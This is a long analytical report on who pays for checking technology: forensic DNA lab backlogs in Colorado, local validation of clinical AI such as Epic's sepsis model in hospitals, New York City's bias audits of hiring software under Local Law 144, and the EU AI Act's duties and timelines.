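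CBI had hoped to reach its 90-day goal by September 2026, but it moved the date to November after two scientists retired and two became managers. Westword reports that the average for sexual assault cases was 185 days at the end of June, barely better than in January, although the backlog had fallen from 629 cases to 493.

New software also takes up experts' time, because FBI standards require a laboratory to validate changes to its software or equipment. Prosecutors rely on these tests when defendants challenge DNA programs. The auditors call the work time-intensive but do not estimate its cost. As a rough illustration, if two scientists each spent three months validating a new program, CBI would test about 50 fewer cases. Sending those cases to private laboratories would cost about $100,000, on top of the price of the software.

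A laboratory with a backlog therefore has a reason to keep its old tools, even if new ones would eventually save time. Vendors no longer update the software for some of CBI's instruments to work with the latest version of Windows, so staff have had to disconnect those instruments from the network. An AI tool for interpreting DNA would presumably need validation too, and the scientists best able to validate it already have cases waiting.

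### Backlogs and grants elsewhere

CBI's delays were extreme, but many American laboratories are short of experts. A 2020 report to Congress, which the auditors cite, estimated from data up to 2017 that laboratories needed more than 900 additional forensic scientists. Project Foresight, a research programme at West Virginia University, collects self-reported figures from more than 200 laboratories. The median laboratory took 141 days to finish a DNA case, more than twice Colorado's goal for sexual assault kits.

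A laboratory with a queue may still be keeping up with new work. The Washington State Patrol (2026) received 160 sexual assault kits in July 2026 and tested 162. It had 241 kits waiting, about six and a half weeks of work, and finished 93% of that month's kits within its 45-day goal. Across all types of forensic work, the Illinois State Police received 65,459 assignments in the 2025 fiscal year and completed 65,236. Its backlog of 8,943 assignments was about seven weeks of work. In Oregon, the number of waiting kits stayed in the low 500s for most of 2025, according to Oregon State Police's *Department of State Police Forensic Services Report on Sexual Assault Kits* (2026).

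Many states have required laboratories to test every sexual assault kit by a deadline, but experts told KUNC that staffing and funding have not increased to match. Some laboratories meet the deadline by delaying other work. One state told the Colorado auditors that it finished kits in under 80 days on average but sometimes took more than a year to test DNA from property crimes. Victims of crimes that the deadline does not cover then wait longer.

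Federal grants are a small and uncertain part of the budget. CBI's forensic section received $1.8 million from the federal government in the 2025 fiscal year, about 7% of its revenue. Its main federal grant for DNA work pays for overtime, equipment, validation and some outsourcing. The award for October 2024 to September 2026 was $627,214, 30% less than the one from two years earlier. Another Colorado laboratory has relied on federal grants for ten years to employ two of its three DNA scientists. Several local laboratories told the auditors they worried that the change of federal administration would affect their grants.

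Since 2015, a separate federal programme has given state and local laboratories $320 million to test sexual assault kits, which has led to more than 100,000 tests and 1,500 convictions. One-off efforts like this can clear old cases without preventing new backlogs. Colorado collected 3,542 untested kits from local police and had cleared them by 2016, but KSUT (2025) reports that waits began to rise again in the following years.

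### How Connecticut recovered

Connecticut's state laboratory shows that a failing laboratory can make a lasting recovery. In the early 2010s it lost its accreditation, and it had failed to enter more than 10,000 offenders' DNA samples in the national database. Testing delays had left a serial rapist free. For most of the past decade, however, the laboratory has returned sexual assault kit results within 30 days, half the time state law allows.

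KUNC describes several changes behind the recovery. The state put a trained scientist in charge and spent heavily on the laboratory, which now has about 40 scientists and an annual budget of more than $13 million. It also won five federal grants, totaling almost $8 million, for testing kits. A team examines each kit on arrival and decides which evidence is most likely to give a result, so scientists don't have to test everything. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much each contributed. Michael Lawlor, a former state official who helped oversee the overhaul, blames the original failure mainly on poor leadership but also recalls the governor promising "whatever it takes."

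The state has continued to pay since the crisis ended. It has allocated $2.5 million over three years for equipment, software and supplies, partly to replace federal money that will run out. Colorado's $3 million for outsourcing, by contrast, was a one-time payment that did not fund training for new scientists.

Using Connecticut as a model, CBI estimated in spring 2025 that it would need another $3 million a year and 20 more positions, 17 of them for scientists, to meet the 60-day goal. Even if lawmakers had approved the money immediately, inexperienced recruits would not have finished training until about mid-2027.

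## Hospitals that must test clinical AI for themselves

A hospital that buys software to predict which patients will become seriously ill has to find out whether it works there, much as a crime laboratory does with a new DNA program. The people best able to test it already have patients to treat or other systems to run, and testing brings in no money. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health But May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) explains that hospitals have to fit AI into payment methods designed for medical care, so the technology usually becomes a new cost in the IT budget.

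### Why a tool has to be tested where staff will use it

A prediction tool learns patterns from past patients' records, and those patterns depend on who the patients were and how their hospital treated them. One example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. At a community hospital, most patients with sepsis may already have it when they arrive. A specialist centre has more patients who develop it during long, complicated treatment, which is harder to predict. One hospital may take a blood count on arrival and another two hours later, so the tool at the second hospital has less data during those two hours. If the tool uses an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, it may give its highest scores to patients whose doctors already suspect it.

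A tool can also become less accurate after it has passed its first test. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals that prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with cancer patients. During the pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that measured the decline, said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Even switching laboratory providers can make an algorithm less accurate.

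Local validation, which means validation on the hospital's own patients, has five main steps.

| Step | The work | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble data | Extract the tool's scores and match them to patient records | IT staff with access to the records, and an analyst |
| Compare predictions with outcomes | Decide what counts as a correct prediction, then count hits, misses and false alarms | Clinicians and a statistician |
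| Check subgroups | Repeat the comparison by age, sex and ethnicity | An analyst who knows how reliable those records are |
| Set an alert threshold | Choose the score at which the tool alerts staff | The clinicians who will answer the alerts |
| Monitor | Repeat the comparison regularly, and after changes in software or practice | An analyst, for as long as the tool is in use |

The comparison produces two especially useful figures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient raises sensitivity but usually causes more false alarms.

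Checking a model's results by subgroup can reveal faults that do not show in the overall figures. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes a Stanford test of Epic's model for estimating a patient's risk of dying within a year. Epic is the largest US vendor of electronic health records. Among cancer inpatients, the model flagged 27% of those whom doctors considered at high risk. But it flagged only 2 of the 22 high-risk Hispanic patients whose race the records listed as "Other", and none of the 13 men among them. These numbers are small, and the doctors' judgement may have been wrong, so the result justifies investigation but does not prove bias.

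### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model combined facts about each patient using the same fixed weights at every hospital.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test that compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays with records of which patients had developed sepsis. The model's AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* calls far below the advertised performance. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

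At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It still flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83 (fairly good) in outside tests of the model.

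Michigan's researchers did the work of testing the model, but every hospital that had it could learn from their study. Before the study, a hospital without its own analysts had little to rely on except the vendor's figures.

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it combines many small decision trees and trains on local data, using a widely accepted clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four large health systems, and it outperformed the first version at all four. The table shows its results when each health system chose the threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

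| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because there was no early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The difference between the two hospitals' thresholds is the best argument for local testing. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have faced more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

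Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so some patients met the definition of sepsis before they had a usable score (last row). At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of cases. The model could catch 60% of the other 70%, or about 42% of the total.

Staff also have to check the alerts. By these figures, for every 10,000 visits and stays, Michigan would catch about 250 cases and have about 1,640 false alarms. MetroHealth, which has fewer patients with sepsis, would catch about 110 and have about 400 false alarms. If ruling out each false alarm took a nurse five minutes, the total would be 137 hours at Michigan and 33 at MetroHealth. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues point out that it cannot make them more accurate.

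All four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Which hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota led a 2025 study in *Health Affairs* of how hospitals evaluate predictive models, based on a 2023 national survey. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system, or built their own models. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources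 were buying models "off the shelf" that might not suit their patients.

By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, according to results from the 2024 survey published by ONC, the federal health IT office. Of those hospitals, 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% had tested them for bias. Both shares had risen since 2023, but not among independent hospitals.

| Hospitals that tested all or most models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 |
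|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 47% |

The gap in accuracy testing between system members and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in one year. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the survey, which asks about tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A small member hospital could truthfully say yes because the system's main hospital had run a test. A shared test is still better than none, and it costs each hospital much less than running its own. The 95 organisations with Epic's new sepsis model average nearly eight hospitals each, so one team of analysts can serve several hospitals.

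The hospitals also reported on themselves, and only about half of those surveyed replied. Of the users, 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. A hospital that reported testing for accuracy might have done a thorough study or a quick comparison.

Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was much more pessimistic, saying he did not believe that a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, KFF Health News reports. That is too strong if taken literally, because Michigan had done it in 2021. But the systems that publish such studies tend to be large and employ researchers. At Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres in the Midwest, a governance committee vets new AI products. A senior doctor there told Axios (*Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024) that he had 22 emails from AI companies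 in his inbox and did not know whether anyone had validated their products.

### What a test costs

Lu and colleagues kept unusually detailed records of the time they spent testing two models in three parts of Stanford's health system. The work took 145, 88 and 111 person-hours, an average of 115, and lasted 8 to 10 months from start to finish.

The team spent much of that time getting a standard to compare the models with. Waiting to see which patients died would have taken at least a year, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if each patient died within one or two years. Answering took the doctors about 20 hours, and designing and running a scheme that rewarded them with chocolates took nearly 50. Processing and analysing the data took about 140 hours, even though Stanford already stored much of it in a standard format. The team thought it could repeat the work in about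 75 hours per setting, now that it had written the code and prepared the presentations. A sepsis test might also be quicker, because the hospital can identify most cases from its records within days.

Suppose a small rural hospital has annual revenue of $30 million and an operating margin of 1%, which leaves a surplus of $300,000. At $100 an hour, one 115-hour test would cost $11,500, or about 4% of the surplus. The hospital could probably afford that once. But hospitals with AI reported an average of nine uses for it in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Nine tests would take half a year of one analyst's time and about a third of the surplus, before any monitoring. Many rural hospitals are losing money and would have no surplus to spend.

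Large hospitals find the work expensive too. The head of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, told Fierce Healthcare that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models (*CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*). He did not name the hospital or say what the money covered, so the figure is only a rough guide. *Paying for clinical AI* recommends that hospitals add up the cost of validation, monitoring and oversight before they compare products, because the vendor's bill does not include them.

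A small hospital also has too few patients to measure accuracy well, and money cannot solve that. Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months. Suppose a small hospital treats 40 in a year and the model catches 24 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the true sensitivity runs from about 45% to 75%, so the hospital could not tell a poor model from a good one. It would need about 370 cases, which would take nine years, to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points.

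### Checking notes and messages

Hospitals now use generative AI more widely than predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals had software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. AI drafts messages to patients at 42% of hospitals and discharge summaries at 34%. Critical access hospitals were less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but the study found no significant difference for generative AI.

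Even after validation, a clinician has to check each note. The clinician was at the appointment and can usually spot an invented symptom quickly, but a missing one is easier to overlook. In an early Stanford test, models summarizing patients' medical histories had a 35% error rate at best. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, gave KFF Health News the example of a summary that leaves out the word "fever". Newer models should do better, but rarer omissions may be harder to catch because readers stop expecting them.

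AI can still save clinicians a good deal of time. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, clinicians who collected research data from patient records took a median of 9.4 minutes per patient by hand and 3.6 minutes with AI help, a review ratio of about 0.38. With AI, the main recurring input was the expert's checking time. Facts extracted from a record are easier to check than a note about a new conversation, so the ratio for notes could well be different.

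Whether clinicians keep the time they save depends on the hospital. Suppose a doctor writes 20 notes a day at five minutes each. At a ratio of 0.38, the AI would save about an hour. If the hospital then added three 20-minute appointments, they would fill that hour and give the doctor three more notes to check. A hospital has some reason to do this because it can bill for appointments but not for the software licence.

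There is not yet good evidence that hospital AI increases staff workloads overall. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, which looked at reports from Chinese hospitals, found continuing duties such as physician review but no proof of a net increase. It suggests that hospitals record how long a task takes before they introduce AI, and afterwards how long staff spend on review and correction. They should also distinguish between time that staff actually save and checking that they absorb on top of their existing duties.

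### Shared laboratories, disclosure and federal review

If hundreds of hospitals use the same model, one laboratory could do much of the testing for all of them. CHAI's leaders proposed this in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), and the Biden administration supported the idea. CHAI planned about 30 laboratories to cover different regions and populations.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) never settled who would pay for its planned AI assurance laboratories. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met to discuss the plan, and they were still asking who the customers would be and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* notes that a rural hospital probably lacks the budget or staff to validate a vendor's claims, and some attendees hoped the laboratories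 would help.

The plan collapsed in early 2025. CHAI's head, Brian Anderson, now calls it a misstep and says hospitals turned out to want help monitoring the tools they already had. In May 2025 CHAI certified a smaller partnership, in which a company called BeeKeeperAI tests heart failure models on data from two medical schools. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* explains that the partnership could test a model on nationally representative data but not provide local validation. The American Heart Association is working on a similar laboratory for heart disease models.

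Federal support had also ended. In October 2025, two senior health officials wrote in the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that they would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs". They accused CHAI of acting as a regulator and objected to its ties to the previous administration. Other critics had complained that large technology companies in CHAI could use the labs to keep out smaller competitors. Conflicts of interest are a fair concern when vendors help design the tests, but the officials did not offer small hospitals another way to get their tools tested.

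Accreditation puts more of the work on hospitals. CHAI has partnered with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and has released a framework for future guidance on responsible AI use. Such guidance can specify what a good test includes, but a hospital without an analyst still needs someone to run it. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes software that the American College of Radiology offers for testing models on local data and monitoring them. With this software, departments don't each have to build their own.

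Vendor disclosure costs hospitals less than local testing. Since January 2025, federal rules have required vendors of certified health record systems to tell users how they developed and tested the predictive tools they supply. A small hospital can use this information to check whether a vendor tested a model at similar hospitals. In December 2025, the government proposed to reduce the burden on vendors by dropping this requirement. Each hospital would then have to request the information itself, and a small one may not get it.

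The FDA reviews some clinical AI as medical devices before vendors can sell it, and by early 2025 it had approved nearly a thousand products. In *Obermeyer Written Testimony* (2025), submitted to a House committee, the researcher Ziad Obermeyer criticises the review as long and opaque. He wants the FDA to concentrate on how well a model predicts outcomes in representative data that was not used to develop it. Every hospital would then have a comparable figure at no cost to itself, but would still have to decide which threshold to use.

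At a June 2026 event recorded in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), a department official said that people who responded to its call for comments wanted similar help, with governance and with evaluating and benchmarking AI. The department is also funding research on software to help people supervise clinical AI after hospitals start using it.

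### The case for central testing

The case for letting vendors do the testing is stronger than it was in 2021. Epic's own tests of the second sepsis model at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the independent study found 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's figures were therefore a fair guide to how well the model would rank patients at other large hospitals. A vendor can also pool enough cases to detect a fault that affects a small group of patients, which a hospital with 40 sepsis cases a year cannot do. Requiring every small hospital to run its own study would be expensive, and the results would often be too uncertain to use.

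But the first model did not perform as well elsewhere as Epic had reported, and outsiders discovered this only by testing the model themselves. Even an accurate AUROC is a poor guide to how many alerts nurses will get. For example, the second model's AUROC was higher at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a smaller share of the patients it flagged at MetroHealth had sepsis.

A small hospital could therefore rely on an independent central test for accuracy and do only the local check that takes the least staff time. It could run the model for a month without showing staff the alerts, count how many each threshold would have produced, and choose a threshold its nurses could handle. This takes an analyst hours instead of weeks, but it would not show which patients the model had missed. To find those patients, ten hospitals with 40 sepsis cases each could combine their data and have enough cases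 within a year. They would need to share an analyst, and Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program may be a way to build this kind of capacity.

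## New York City's audits of hiring software

Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, employers must have an independent auditor test some of the software they use to screen job applicants for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. Hospitals, by contrast, largely decide for themselves whether to test a prediction tool on their own patients. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the law was the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial software.

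### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Two employers could therefore use the same tool in different ways, and only one of them would need an audit.

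The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for the audit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), says the employer must publish a summary of the audit that gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool will assess.

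DCWP enforces the law. Penalties range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023), and they can accrue daily. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using the tool, or to do anything else, because of a bad result. But other laws against discrimination still apply, so publishing the result could help someone bring a case.

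### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the audit uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

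US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good workers. With enough applicants, a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1 for every group.

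### The employer pays and decides

The employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either, but DCWP does not approve auditors. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. They learned that some employers had another department do early audits and decided that this was independent enough. Several of the auditors also sold advice to their clients. Wright and colleagues point out that outside auditors of air pollution have reported false data.

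Vendors often hold the data auditors need. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not a software company based elsewhere, so the employer and the auditor have to persuade the vendor to cooperate. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors worried about exposing their systems and that non-disclosure agreements got in the way. These negotiations lengthen audits, and the employer presumably pays for much of the extra time.

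Some employers never collected demographic data on their applicants. DCWP's rules forbid auditors from guessing an applicant's race or sex, but auditors said such guessing still happens, often from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed half of its applicants were women.

DCWP lets employers that use the same tool pool their data for an audit, which can spread the cost. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time.

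An employer can avoid the cost of an audit by deciding that the law does not cover its tool. Whether the law applies depends on how much weight recruiters give the tool's score, which outsiders cannot see, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. Auditors described the law's definition of a covered tool as a large loophole. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also leave much of the audit method open, including how the auditor gets access to the system, what evidence to collect, and whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

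### Why a missing audit proves little

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each search.

| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
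| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers in general. The students could also have missed notices that employers send only after someone applies.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such software, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover it. An employer might also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted its audit where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, possibly because of the law, and so would have no audit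 to find.

Several auditors said that clients had paid to audit a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the report. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Their impressions are weak evidence about the whole market, but we would expect this difference if employers mainly publish good results.

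Withholding a bad result can make financial sense. If an employer had a 1% chance of being caught and fined the maximum of $547,500 a year, its expected fine would be $5,475, about the same as 27 hours of an auditor's time at $200 an hour. Publishing a low ratio gives potential plaintiffs and federal regulators evidence they would otherwise struggle to get. Wright and colleagues say that discrimination cases can cost far more than the city's fines, although the federal settlement they cite, over a tool that rejected older applicants, was for $365,000.

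### What a published audit can hide

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months gathering every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. One audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some based on small groups, so the 53% figure is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The larger problem is that even a good ratio may be a poor guide to how an employer's applicants fare.

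The examples in this table are hypothetical, but each shows a problem that the researchers identified.

| Problem | Example | Published ratio for women | Ratio that may apply in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, but 20 more applicants did not give their sex | 0.80 | From 0.67 to 1, if all 20 are women |
| Pooled data | A large employer advances half of its 1,000 men and half of its 1,000 women; a small one advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women | 0.95 | 0.40 at the small employer |
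| Scores measured at the median | 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 4 are women | 1 | 0.25 |

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be under the deliberately extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. Under that assumption, 70% of the ratios were below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

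Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous applicants.

If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor can use test data, for which DCWP sets no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would tend to produce good ratios no matter how biased the real tool was. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed", even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

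### A regulator that waits for complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators routed only 3 correctly. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law.

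Better call handling would help, but applicants first have to know they have something to report. DCWP's guide lists four things a complaint should include.

| What DCWP asks for | What an applicant is likely to know |
|---|---|
| Details of the job | Enough, from the advertisement |
| Name and type of the tool | Often neither, because the notice does not have to name the tool |
| The notice, if there was one | Whether they received or found one |
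| An explanation of the suspected violation | Very little, since it may depend on how recruiters used the score |

The guide's example of a violation is an employer that uses a tool without giving notice. But an applicant who gets no notice usually has no reason to think software was involved. Even an applicant who suspects it would not know whether the employer gave the score enough weight for the law to apply. Two complaints in two years are therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

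DCWP checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. If all 17 are real and include the one DCWP found, DCWP caught about 6% of them. Nobody has established how many are real, because DCWP declined to investigate them all fully.

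Limited resources, which DCWP gave as its reason for relying on complaints, were only part of the problem. Its reviewers did not use the agency's enforcement workbook or consult the technical specialists at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. These steps would have taken some staff time but would not have required the agency to hire its own experts.

DCWP took the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had already done the slow work of finding the audits. As a result, it checked only employers that had published something. An employer may therefore attract the regulator's attention if it posts a flawed audit, but probably won't if it posts nothing.

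### The agency's response and the changes in 2026

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency promised to track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the city's technical specialists and use methods such as interviews and software demonstrations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

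Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt say that it permits proactive enforcement. Either way, the agency read 32 published audits without needing a complaint, and it said it did not do more because it lacked resources.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the agency's budget, staff and technical capabilities, including a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated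 employment tools affect employees.

The agency will have to balance audits of hiring software against its other work. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the agency's new division helped recover $131.5 million for food delivery workers and plans to strengthen wage enforcement. A case under Local Law 144 brings in much less money and does not compensate applicants.

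Changing the law could make the remaining checks easier. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send each audit to the regulator, which would post them all in one place. Filing a finished report should take an employer minutes, and nobody would have to search hundreds of websites for it. However, a public register would not reveal employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt. Wright and colleagues would address that by covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. DCWP could then tell from what the software does whether an employer must have an audit, without first finding out how its recruiters make decisions.

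## The EU AI Act: costs for small firms and staffing of authorities

New York's law makes employers responsible for audits, whereas the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the first responsibility to the company that builds the system. The Act covers any developer that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The developer has to test a risky system once, before selling it. But a small developer may not be able to afford this testing, and governments have been slow to set up the public authorities meant to check on developers.

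### Who checks what

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either systems with listed uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and scoring borrowers, or systems that affect the safety of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

| Checker | Main duties for high-risk systems | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the Act says "provider") | Test accuracy, check training data, document the system, run a quality management system, monitor the system after sale | The developer, and its customers through the price |
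| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs | The deployer |
| Notified body | Examine some systems before sale | The developer, through fees |
| Market surveillance authority | Check systems already on the market, demand documents, order corrections, impose fines | Mostly taxpayers |

Before selling a high-risk AI system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets EU requirements. Developers do this themselves for almost all the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Among these, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out the assessments. The first outsider to examine the evidence for a hiring tool may therefore be a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products already on sale. Products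 already covered by EU safety laws follow the procedures in those laws, which often involve a notified body.

Many small developers build on someone else's system, and a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the original developer's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the original developer must then provide documentation, information about known faults and technical access for testing. The original developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide.

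### What applies now

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The main dates below come mostly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, national authorities and general-purpose AI models |
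| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including many on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that creates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products (originally August 2027) |

No developer has yet had to meet the high-risk rules, so every estimate of their cost is a forecast.

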